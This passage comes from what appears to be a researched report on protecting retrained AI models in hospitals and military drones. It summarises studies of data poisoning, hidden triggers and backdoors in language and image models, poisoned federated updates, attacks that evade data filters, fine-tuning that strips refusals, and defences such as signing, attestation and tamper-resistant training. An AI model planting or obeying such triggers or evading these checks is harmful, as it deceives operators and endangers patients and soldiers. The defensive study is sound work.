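Here *n* is the total number of training examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones. With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 80% for a dataset of 1,000 and 76% for one of 100,000. Other formulas could fit about as well, so applying this one outside the tested range is unsafe.

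They also used OpenAI's tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 made poisoning harder, raising the number of examples needed from 20 to 90, which is still a small number.

An operator who chooses between tuned models by their scores on a test of general ability could pick a poisoned one. On a set of easy science questions, the original Llama 3.1 scored 95%, a version tuned on clean data scored 50%, and a version tuned with 100 poisoned examples scored 75%. Part of the drop from the original's score came from models that no longer answered with a single letter.

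Later training can weaken a trigger. After training on at least 100 examples of correct behaviour, the German trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo worked less than 30% of the time. In a smaller model poisoned during initial training, similar examples removed the trigger almost completely. However, Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which triggers survived, particularly in larger models. Poison from initial training may therefore disappear before an operator receives the model, but poison in the operator's own data arrives after the vendor's safety tuning, and there may be no later training to remove it.

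### False medical information

Poisoning can also change a model's ordinary answers, without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles, which replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of three topics. Models trained on the altered data repeated more misinformation on that topic and gave more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

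The team then tried much smaller amounts. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 false articles about vaccines, 0.001% of the training text, increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that at that level more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information, though a clean model would presumably have made some of those errors too. Standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study's researchers work. A program that checked answers against known medical relationships caught 91.9% of the malicious content.

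In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to local retraining. They fine-tuned models on answers concerning 1,000 hospital patients and tested them on 200 others. The poisoned answers discouraged COVID-19 vaccination, added a dangerous drug combination or ordered unnecessary scans. The table shows how often each model made these recommendations.

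| Model and recommendation | Before tuning | Clean answers | Poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, vaccine | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o, dangerous drug pair | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, MRI scan | 29.9% | 45.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, vaccine | 99.5% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, dangerous drug pair | 3.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MRI scan | 36.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

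The damage barely affected scores on medical exam questions. The GPT-4o version that discouraged vaccination scored 78.9%, compared with 81.9% for its clean counterpart, and the version that ordered extra scans scored slightly higher than its counterpart.

These attacks needed a lot of poisoned data. Harm grew with the share of poisoned answers, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at about 75%. The attack in the 250-document study needed far less, probably because it used a trigger. If a trigger appears only in poisoned examples, no clean example contradicts what the model learns about it. Here, clean and poisoned answers gave opposite advice about similar patients, so enough clean answers could outweigh the poisoned ones. A hospital whose archive is mostly sound is therefore better protected against general misinformation than against a hidden trigger.

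### Downloaded datasets and shared prompts

The May 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that organisations often take tuning data from crowdsourcing or open communities, where vetting is difficult. *PoisonForge* (2026) models an attacker who adds poisoned examples, about 1% of the total and as few as ten, to a dataset that others download. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) studies a similar risk with ClinVar, a public database that laboratories consult when judging whether a genetic variant causes disease.

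Small trained files can carry triggers too. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studied learned prompts, which are short strings of numbers that adapt a medical image model to a task without changing the model's weights. In earlier work, triggers hidden in such prompts succeeded more than 90% of the time without reducing accuracy on normal images. Khan and colleagues moved poisoned prompts between four models and tested them on six sets of X-ray and tissue images. Some triggers still worked on a different model, depending on the dataset and the model they were made for. One shared file could therefore put two hospitals at risk even if they use different vendors.

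### How one site's update spreads

Hospitals that can't pool patient records can still combine what their models learn. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning, in which the data stay at each site and only the trained updates go to a central server. The server combines them by federated averaging:

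*w*_new = *w*_old + Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) Δₖ

Δₖ is the change that site *k* made to the weights, *n*ₖ is its number of training examples and *n* is the total across all sites. The server sends the new weights to every site, and the next round begins.

Suppose ten hospitals have equal amounts of data. Nine raise a model weight by 0.1, and one corrupted hospital lowers it by 2. The average change is (9 × 0.1 − 2)/10, or −0.11, so all ten hospitals receive a model whose weight has moved in the wrong direction. A hospital can also gain influence by overstating how much data it has. If the corrupted hospital claims nine times as many examples as it has, its update counts for half of the average.

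A hidden trigger may not need such an extreme update. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, imagine 50 hospitals that each contribute 20,000 examples. If 250 of one hospital's examples are poisoned, they make up about 1.25% of its contribution but only 0.025% of the total. Privacy rules may also stop the central team from inspecting the examples. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a poisoned update could go unnoticed for more than a year, but they describe their scenarios as projections, not documented incidents.

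Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that militaries are increasingly considering battlefield learning for drones. If drones share updates, an enemy who deceives one crew could also affect other crews' drones.

### Robust averaging and unusual hospitals

Robust averaging limits the influence of extreme updates. The server can cap the size of each change or use the median, which is the middle value when the changes are sorted by size. But an honest hospital may also send an extreme update. Suppose the tenth site is a children's hospital whose patients' X-rays differ from adults', and training on its data produces a change of 1.1. The table compares the effect on the shared weight in each case.

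| Method | Corrupted site sends −2 | Children's hospital sends 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| Changes capped at 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The median removes both the attack and the children's hospital's contribution completely, while the cap weakens both. The server can't distinguish an attacker's update from one that reflects unusual patients using the numbers alone.

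Holding an outlying update and asking the hospital about it would be better than discarding it automatically. The children's hospital could also keep a separate adapter for its own patients, so it doesn't depend on the shared average. Neither robust method guarantees safety, because an attacker can keep a harmful update within the normal range. Abtahi and colleagues judge robust averaging inadequate against sophisticated attacks of this kind.

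### Defences open to non-specialists

Provenance records are the easiest defence. For each example, the retraining tool can store who collected it, when, where and with what device, or which website it came from. These records don't detect poison, but if a source later proves unreliable, staff can remove everything it supplied and retrain from the vendor's weights. They would not help with the marked trucks, because the crew's own drone filmed them. Signed model files can confirm who issued an adapter, but not whether its maker was honest.

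Screening works best on small datasets. If 50 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, a person who reads 60 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the same 50 are hidden among 100,000, the chance is 3%, and the person would have to read about 6,000 examples to raise it to 95%. A local team may therefore be able to check its own data more thoroughly than a vendor can check a vast collection, provided a person would recognise a bad example.

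Automatic checks are weaker. In *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, Blake, whose company sells such security technology, recommends screening the format and values of new data before retraining. These checks catch corrupted files but would miss a photograph of a marked truck, which has the right format and normal values. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) notes that hospital security teams have few detection tools they can simply install.

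Some poison may be impossible to filter out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. It worked even when the defender knew exactly how the poison had entered the dataset. The researchers recommend inspecting models' internals and auditing them after training, which an operator would need the vendor to do.

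Quarantine means keeping new data out of training until someone has had time to check it. A hospital could wait two weeks and ask a second department to confirm unusual records, and a drone crew could wait for a report from another sensor. The delay helps only if new information arrives in the meantime. Waiting does the most harm when an enemy is adapting and the unit has no connection. A crew that can't wait could train one version with the new batch and another without it, using the one trained on the new batch only for advice.

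Comparing the retrained model with a clean one is probably the most useful defence after training. Before release, this comparison reveals general damage and changes in routine recommendations, such as a sudden fall in vaccine advice, but it reveals a trigger only if the trigger is in the test data. Running the old model alongside the new one in daily use gives another chance to find a trigger, because their outputs will visibly differ if the old model flags a marked launcher and the new one misses it. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing several earlier versions in this way, but nobody has validated their scheme in clinics.

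The clean model should be the vendor's original, since recent local versions may all contain the same poison. Running two models takes more computing power, and someone has to review their disagreements, many of which will reflect real improvements in the retrained model. The original also can't help with a launcher it never learned to recognise.

Checking the weights requires a clean model too. Yang and colleagues found that adapters trained on poisoned answers tended to have larger weights, but without a clean adapter for comparison, nobody could tell what counted as large. They also found that rewording users' questions cut the attack's success rate against tuned GPT-4o by about 43 percentage points on average, but by only about 10 points when the attacker had included reworded questions in the training data.

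If a check finds a trigger, the safest response is to return to the vendor's weights and leave out the suspect data. Repair is sometimes possible. Khan and colleagues trained a new prompt on a small set of clean, labelled images while pushing it away from the poisoned one. This reduced the trigger's effect more consistently than blurring or compressing the images, and largely preserved normal accuracy. To do this, a hospital would need specialists and images it could be sure were clean.

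## Controls on who may change a model and which parts

A technical lock is any hardware, software or training measure that prevents or limits changes to a model. The most familiar kind restricts access. For example, a hospital might let any doctor correct a label but only one clinical scientist install a retrained model, and a vendor might let customers add an adapter but not alter the original weights. Such locks can keep a file from an unknown source or a clerk's hasty experiment from reaching patients, but they can also block a soldier who has a good reason to change the model and cannot reach the vendor.

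### From a request to a running model

Suppose a ward has retrained its X-ray model on images from the portable scanner and wants to install the new version. Up to five controls can block that version before it scores its first patient.

| Lock | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User permissions | Changes by people without the right role | Stolen passwords, and mistakes by authorised staff |
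| Signed model files | Loading an altered or unknown file | Loading a bad model that a trusted person signed |
| Secure boot | Replacing the software that checks signatures | Attacks on approved software after start-up |
| Remote attestation | Giving a decryption key to an altered machine | Flaws in the approved software |
| Encrypted weights | Reading or retraining a stolen copy | Misuse of the model through its normal controls |

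User permissions are the cheapest of the five controls. The software gives each account a role, so a nurse can tag images, a senior doctor can start training and a clinical scientist can install the retrained model. This prevents most accidental changes, as long as staff don't share logins. The other four controls are meant to stop people who try to bypass the permissions, for example by copying a new model file directly onto the machine.

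### How a signature exposes one changed weight

Signing starts with a hash, a number of fixed length that a program calculates from everything in a file. In a simplified example, a model has four weights, 12, 7, 30 and 5. The program starts from 0, and for each weight it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the weight, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The totals are 12, 379, 812 and 252, and the last total is the file's hash. If someone changes the third weight from 30 to 31, the third total becomes 813 and the hash becomes 283.

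Comparing the file with a list of correct hashes isn't enough, because whoever altered the file could alter the list too. The vendor therefore signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret, and each device carries the matching public key. In RSA, a widely used method, the calculation is

signature = hash^*d* mod *n*

hash = signature^*e* mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*, *d* is the private key, and *e* and *n* form the public key. With toy values of *d* = 413, *e* = 17 and *n* = 3,233, the signature for 252 is 647.

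Before loading the model, the device raises 647 to the 17th power, divides by 3,233 and gets a remainder of 252. It then hashes the file and loads it only if the hash is also 252. The original file passes, but the altered file hashes to 283, so the device rejects it. An attacker would need the private key to produce a signature for 283. Anyone could work out the toy key by factoring 3,233 into 53 × 61, but a real *n* has about 600 digits, far too many to factor in practice. Real systems also use a much stronger hash, such as SHA-256, so that nobody can find a different file with the same hash.

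The signature shows where the file came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not how well the model works. The retrained X-ray model could miss collapsed lungs on images from the old scanner and still have a valid signature.

Legitimate retraining changes the hash too, so a device that trusts only the vendor's key will reject every local update. Someone at the hospital needs a second key that the device trusts. The retraining tool could sign a new version automatically once it passes the release check, so the signature at least depends on passing a test.

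Old versions remain validly signed, so an attacker could reinstall one with a known flaw. A device can guard against this by refusing anything older than its current version, but that rule would also prevent a rollback. A short list of older versions that the device may still load would allow rollbacks while still guarding against the attack.

### The OpenSSF signing standard

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, set a common format for these signatures. One signature covers a list of hashes for all of a model's files, including its weights, settings and sometimes datasets (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). A device would therefore also detect a change to the image-preparation settings, which in the fetal ultrasound study affected the error far more than fine-tuning did.

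The standard lets an organisation use its existing company keys, sign with a certificate it made itself, or use "keyless" signing, which normally ties the signature to an online login. Anyone can make their own certificate, so a valid signature means little unless the device has a list of trusted keys. A unit without a connection would need stored keys or its own signing server.

Adoption has begun with the sites that distribute models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company, says Google's Kaggle is adopting the standard too. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out maturity levels for organisations that want to adopt signing in stages.

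A signature on a download site does not protect a hospital if the hospital's machine never checks it. Maruseac recommends checking the signature each time someone uploads a model, selects it for deployment, or uses it as the input for another model. The last check would cover fine-tuning.

The group also plans to add signed details of the training data, the model version and the hardware, which would help a hospital trace a fault. If the file also carried signed test results, the hospital would know who had vouched for the model's quality, though it would still have to judge whether the tests were good.

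### Secure boot and remote attestation

A signature check is software, so someone who controls the machine could replace it with a version that accepts any file. Secure boot prevents this. A small program fixed in the chip checks the signature of the first software to load, that software checks the next, and so on up to the program that loads the model. If any signature is wrong, the machine doesn't start normally.

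Remote attestation lets another computer confirm what software a machine is running. As the machine starts, its hardware records a hash of each piece of software. The vendor's server then sends a random number, and the hardware signs the number and the recorded hashes with a built-in key and returns them. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old reply. The server compares the recorded hashes with a list of hashes of approved software.

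Attestation is useful because the vendor can withhold access to the model until the check succeeds. *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the machine receives the model's decryption key only after attestation. Until then, the weights on its disk are encrypted, so a thief who copies the disk cannot retrain the model.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

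An ordinary machine has to decrypt the weights into memory before it can use them, and an administrator could copy them from there. Confidential computing isolates and encrypts data while the chips process it. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, this protection covers model weights and fine-tuning data, and works on a customer's own premises with the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. In principle, a hospital could retrain a vendor's model without showing the vendor its patients' images or receiving a readable copy of the weights.

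NVIDIA reports that protected models run at up to 98% of normal speed, but this figure is for using a model, not training one. Protecting several chips at once has been harder. On systems with eight H100 or H200 chips, one protected mode leaves the links between chips unencrypted to gain speed. The newer B200 and B300 systems encrypt those links. VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first system to protect a whole rack, with 72 graphics processors and 36 central processors. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported at the system's launch in January that partners would start to offer it in the second half of the year.

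Other companies' chips may lack this protection. The Substack writer elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs did not yet support it. If even one machine holding a vendor's weights is poorly protected, the weights are at risk.

NVIDIA's list of supported chips includes the RTX PRO 6000, a card that fits in a single computer, so a drone crew's portable retraining kit could use the same protection without a rack of 72 processors. The lack of a connection is a harder problem. Booz Allen sells its Bighorn kit for disconnected environments, where no vendor's server can check the machine and send a key.

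The kit could instead store the decryption key in a security chip that releases it only if the start-up hashes match the approved ones. This works offline, but the vendor can't withdraw the key if an enemy captures the kit. The enemy would also have plenty of time to attack the hardware, for instance by trying to read the signals between a processor and its memory.

### Adapter-only designs

Other controls can limit which parts of a model a person with permission to retrain it can change. In an adapter-only design, the device loads the original weights only if the vendor's signature on them is valid, then adds a separate adapter that the hospital has signed. The retraining tool must never merge the adapter into the original weights. Hugging Face's tool does this when it converts a model for local use.

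Keeping adapter files separate from the base model makes changes easy to undo but does little to limit their effect, since an adapter alone can weaken the model's refusals or cause misbehaviour on subjects unrelated to the retraining.

Because the file is small, a unit with a very poor link could also send it away for testing. A model might have 32 grids of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, each stored in 16 bits. At 12 kilobits per second, the slowest speed in the Hawk tests, sending all those weights would take more than eight days. Sending an adapter with the dimensions of the LoRA example would take about 47 minutes. The vendor could then run the adapter against a private test set and send back a few numbers.

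### Threshold ranges and tested adapters

A vendor can restrict operators further by letting them change only the decision threshold, within a range the vendor has tested. Suppose the X-ray model alerts a doctor at a score of 0.5, and the vendor has measured missed cases and false alarms at every setting from 0.4 to 0.6. The ward can then choose more or fewer alerts and know roughly how many missed cases and false alarms to expect, at least for patients like those in the vendor's test.

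The range of allowed cut-offs can also exclude the correct one. The soldiers who tagged too many trucks as launchers needed a cut-off of 0.625, which a range ending at 0.6 would have blocked. Changing the cut-off also cannot separate a vehicle from a bush if the detector gives both the same score.

A menu of adapters allows larger changes. The vendor might train and test one for snow, one for desert and one for each known camouflage pattern, then sign them all and load them onto the kit before it leaves the base. The crew picks one, and the device can check its signature without a connection. Latent AI's pre-certified options appear to be similar.

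The crew could still pick the wrong adapter, or might want two at once. Ten adapters make 45 possible pairs, and two that work well separately may interfere with each other, so the vendor should either test the pairs or allow only one adapter at a time. A menu of prebuilt adapters suits predictable changes such as weather and terrain, but it can't cover a paint pattern that the enemy adopts after the adapters are built, and such unforeseen changes are the strongest reason to retrain in the field.

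### Tuning on the vendor's own servers

A managed fine-tuning service gives the vendor the most control. The customer uploads examples. The service screens them, trains the model, tests the result and lets the customer use it over a network. The customer never receives the weights, so the vendor can keep its filters in place and switch off a tuned model that turns out to be dangerous.

Screening the customer's data is a weaker safeguard than testing the tuned model, because harmless examples can pass a content filter and still weaken the model's refusals. A tuning service therefore needs to do both, and to test the model with questions on subjects the data did not cover. The customer has to send its data to the vendor, which some hospitals won't accept, and depends on the vendor's decisions about the service, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of self-serve tuning.

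OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a military deployment that uses the same kind of control. The models run only in the cloud, on classified systems, and not on edge devices such as drones, so a unit that loses its link would have no model. OpenAI runs the safety filters, can update them, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. The published terms do not mention fine-tuning, so the deal is better evidence of how a vendor can restrict access than of how it would manage retraining.

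The kits that soldiers can retrain offline appear to be less restricted. Booz Allen's published steps for the Bighorn kit don't include a second person's approval or a signature check, though the kit may have such controls. It is unclear whether any hospital product combines local retraining with the full set of hardware locks.

### Repairs that a lock would delay

When only the manufacturer can fix military equipment, repairs and replacements can be slow and expensive. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reports several examples that General Bradford Gering, the second-ranking officer in the US Marine Corps, gave to a Senate committee. One control panel in an amphibious vehicle costs $3,040.88 to replace and takes about eight months to come back from repair. A trained Marine with access to an original part could fix it in about four hours.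 Marines also built an antenna mast in ten hours for $10, while the manufacturer's version could cost up to $5,644.37 and take more than seven months to arrive.

A first-hand account published by the Atlantic Council describes similar limits. Units rely on a contractor's representative, or try to solve the problem over a hotline and end up shipping the item back.

These are hardware repairs, so they are only partly comparable to changes to an AI model. A bad mast fails visibly and affects one terminal, while a badly retrained detector can look normal, and the crew can copy it to every drone in an afternoon. Retrained detectors therefore need more checking than masts do, but that doesn't justify letting only the vendor check them. A detector that misses a newly painted launcher also puts people at risk for as long as the crew has to wait.

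### Who controls the next version

In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) argue that the US military mostly rents its AI, so it has little control over the models and data behind its decisions. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain key parts, particularly the data systems, even though this will cost more at first. The government would still buy commercial technology where it makes sense.

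The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether Anthropic could change the models the Pentagon used. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that one official cited concern about the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Anthropic replied in a court filing that it had no kill switch and could neither see nor control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)). It added that the Pentagon could test each model before deploying it.

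On 25 September a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. It found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might change Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

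The dissenting judge thought the law targeted sabotage and deception, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar criticism. A California court had set aside a parallel designation in August, and called the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

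The majority's point about updates also applies to signing keys, although the case concerned permitted uses and nobody in it was asking to retrain Claude in the field. If a device accepts only files that the vendor has signed, the vendor decides on every future change to the model, even without a remote switch. An armed force or hospital that depends on such a device should be able to sign its own updates, or at least have an agreement on what happens to the key if the vendor closes or withdraws.

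### Repair rights and trade secrets

CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* explains that a right to repair depends on the technical data rights the US military negotiates when it buys equipment. Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions for the 2027 defence bill that would give the government broad rights to technical data by default. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would have to justify them with clear and convincing evidence.

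The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opposes this, saying the Pentagon can already negotiate for and buy the rights it needs. It prefers a House proposal for third-party mediation and an intellectual property ombudsman. ITIF's *Defense Right-to-Repair Proposals Shouldn’t Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025) accepts that troops need repair information but argues that companies should keep ownership of what they paid to invent, much of which they also sell commercially.

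The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, and the Senate's version failed to reach the floor. POGO, a watchdog group, reported in September that the two chambers were about to negotiate a final text. Contractors had defeated a similar repair provision in the previous year's bill. In farming, Techdirt's *right to repair* reports that US regulators settled with the tractor maker John Deere in July 2026 over its repair restrictions.

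It is unclear how these provisions would apply to an AI model. The equivalent of a repair manual might include the weights, the training software, the original training data, the vendor's test set and a signing key. A military technician with only the weights could retrain a model but could not find out which abilities the new version had lost. The test set is probably the most useful item for safety, but it loses much of its value if people train models on it.

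Rowe and Kearby argue in *Trade Secrecy and the Government's Right To Repair* that trade secret law already offers ways to disclose information under controlled conditions. For a model, a military laboratory could receive the weights and test set under a confidentiality agreement, while field units receive only a retraining tool that uses them in sealed form.

### Two-person approval

A device can require two signatures before it loads a locally retrained model, so that a soldier who trains a bad adapter or steals one key can't install a model alone. The second signature helps most when the second person checks something different, such as the training labels instead of the test score, because two people who read the same misleading report are likely to approve the same bad model.

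Requiring two people to approve a change causes delay when either is unreachable. If each approver is reachable 80% of the time, and their absences are independent, both are reachable only 64% of the time. Naming three approvers and requiring any two of them raises that to about 90%. A small crew may not have three suitable people, but a remote approver could help while the crew has a connection.

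### Time-limited emergency unlocking

Many hospitals let staff open a restricted patient record in an emergency, subject to later review. A retraining kit could work the same way. A commander enters a code stored separately from the kit, and for the next 72 hours the device accepts an adapter signed by only one local person. The vendor's original weights stay locked, and the previous adapter stays on the device. When the 72 hours end, the device returns to the last fully approved version unless someone renews the unlock.

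A crew could keep a temporary change past its expiry by setting the clock back, so the device should measure the period in running hours, on a counter that nobody can reset. The device should switch back to the earlier version between missions and after a warning, because a detector that suddenly stops recognising a new launcher is dangerous. A hospital could switch versions of an X-ray model at a shift handover.

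Frequent use of the emergency option would suggest that the ordinary approval route is too slow. If a ward unlocks its model every week, the hospital should speed up approval or ask the vendor to permit a wider range of changes. If the hospital removed the emergency option, staff would probably turn to workarounds, such as running a separate model on a laptop with no controls.

### Automatic logs

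The device should record every change automatically. A useful entry includes who made the change, when they made it, the hashes of the old and new models, the source of the training data and the test results. It doesn't need patient images. With this record, a hospital that finds that the model missed a collapsed lung could identify which version read the X-ray and retest that version.

To make tampering visible, each entry can include a hash of the one before it:

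*h*ₜ = H(*h*ₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

H is the hash function and *h*ₜ is the hash after entry *t*. If someone edits an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every later one. A person with full control of the device could recalculate the chain, so a copy of the latest hash should be kept off the device. A SHA-256 hash is 256 bits long, which a 12-kilobit-per-second link can send in about a fiftieth of a second. A unit with no link could write the hash on paper.

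## Model weights trained to resist modification

Permissions, signatures and logs depend on a device or service that the vendor set up. They offer no protection once an operator has a readable copy of the weights on an ordinary computer, which anyone can get by downloading an open-weight model. The only protection left is what the vendor built into the weights before release. It should make fine-tuning for forbidden purposes fail without interfering with ordinary use or useful fine-tuning.

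In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed making misuse require so much data and computing that an attacker would do better to train a new model from scratch. In a small test, they largely stopped a language model from learning to identify people's gender without harming its ability to classify their professions.

### Training against a simulated attacker

The vendor has to solve one training problem inside another. In the inner problem, someone starts from the vendor's weights *θ* and fine-tunes them for the forbidden purpose. In the outer problem, the vendor looks for a *θ* from which that fine-tuning goes badly:

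minimise over *θ*: *λ*₁ · average of *L*_block(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ · *L*_keep(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) stands for the weights after the attacker's fine-tuning, and the average covers several kinds of attack. *L*_block is low if the model still fails at the forbidden task after the attack. *L*_keep is low if the released model performs ordinary tasks well, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much each goal counts.

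Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used this approach to build TAR. Its main version restricts knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The vendor first trains the model to scramble its internal numbers when it reads text on the restricted topic. It then repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. Fine-tune the current weights on restricted text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
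2. At points along the way, measure how uncertain the model's next-word predictions are on other restricted text, and calculate which change in the weights would make them more uncertain.
3. Calculate a second change from ordinary text, which keeps the model's predictions accurate and its internal numbers close to their earlier values.
4. Go back to the weights from before the simulated attack and apply both changes to them.

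The last step is

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* (*λ*₁ *g*_block + *λ*₂ *g*_keep)

where *g*_block and *g*_keep are the gradients from steps 2 and 3. Applying *g*_block to the earlier weights is a shortcut, because the program calculated it at the attacked weights, but an exact calculation would have to trace every step of the simulated attack.

The two goals can require opposite changes to the same weight. Suppose *g*_block is 0.5 and *g*_keep is −1 for some weight. If both goals count equally, the sum is −0.5 and the weight rises, which helps the model on ordinary text. If blocking counts four times as much, the sum is 1 and the weight falls.

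Tamirisa and colleagues found that raising a simulated attacker's error did not work, because the attacker soon lowered it again. Training the model to make uncertain predictions worked better because it kept the error high and nearly flat during the attack, which left the basic training rule almost no slope to follow.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested a safeguard called TAR on Llama 3, using multiple-choice questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. On the biosecurity questions, the original model scored 70.5% and the TAR model scored 28.1%. Across 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model's average score after an attack was 35.2%, while models with four other safeguards averaged between 61% and 66%.

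TAR did much less to protect refusals, which an operator is more likely to damage. After fine-tuning attacks, a version built to protect refusals complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3.

### Blocking a task or disabling the model

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to image models and called the goal non-fine-tunable learning. They took a classifier trained on ten simple categories of photograph and tried to stop it from learning a different set of animals and vehicles. After 20 passes through the new training data, the unprotected classifier reached 84.8% accuracy on the new task, a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the protected classifier reached 15.2%. Random guessing would give 10%. The protection lowered the classifier's accuracy on its original task from 99.6% to 96.2%.

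In principle, the vendor of a search-and-rescue detector could use such a method to stop customers from retraining it to recognise faces. However, the researchers tested the method themselves and used small images, so the result is weaker evidence for a detector in the field.

Other methods let the forbidden training proceed but make it ruin the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, describe SEAM, which trains a model until harmful and ordinary data pull its weights in opposite directions. Part of its training error is the similarity of the two gradients:

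*L*_trap(*θ*) = cosine(*g*_harm, *g*_ordinary)

The cosine is −1 when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Suppose *g*_harm is (1, 0) and *g*_ordinary is (−0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine of −0.8. An attacker who takes a step of 0.1 to reduce the harmful error changes the weights by (−0.1, 0). To a first approximation, that step lowers the harmful error by 0.1 but raises the ordinary error by 0.08. After enough such steps, the model is no longer useful for any task, including the harmful one.

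Wang and colleagues report that SEAM's models had very low harm scores after light attacks, and that heavy attacks made their general performance collapse. They also report that tuning the protected models on ordinary tasks, such as sorting news articles and solving maths problems, still worked well.

A collapse is easy to notice, unlike a quiet loss of refusals. But well-intentioned retraining could also cause one. If the poisons unit tuned such a model on its answers about lethal doses, those answers might register as harmful and ruin the chatbot. Staff would need the original weights and a way to find out which examples had caused the damage.

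### Removing dangerous material before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text related to biological threats from the training data would keep models from learning, and so from revealing, that information. The study trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

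The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models still lacked the restricted knowledge after being fine-tuned on harmless encyclopaedia text. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

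Filtering can't be added to an existing model, so a hospital depends on the vendor to have done it. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that a search tool finds. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. They base this partly on other teams' experiments, in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to misuse.

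Like any other model, a filtered model can therefore lose its refusals in a local update, but it would contain less knowledge that is dangerous to reveal.

### Resistance that depended on the test

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and RepNoise, the second of which tries to turn a model's internal representations of harmful requests into noise. Small changes in the test set-up, or chance variation between repeats of the same test, could overturn the finding that these methods resisted retraining. In some runs, the protected models ended up almost as harmful or as knowledgeable as unprotected ones.

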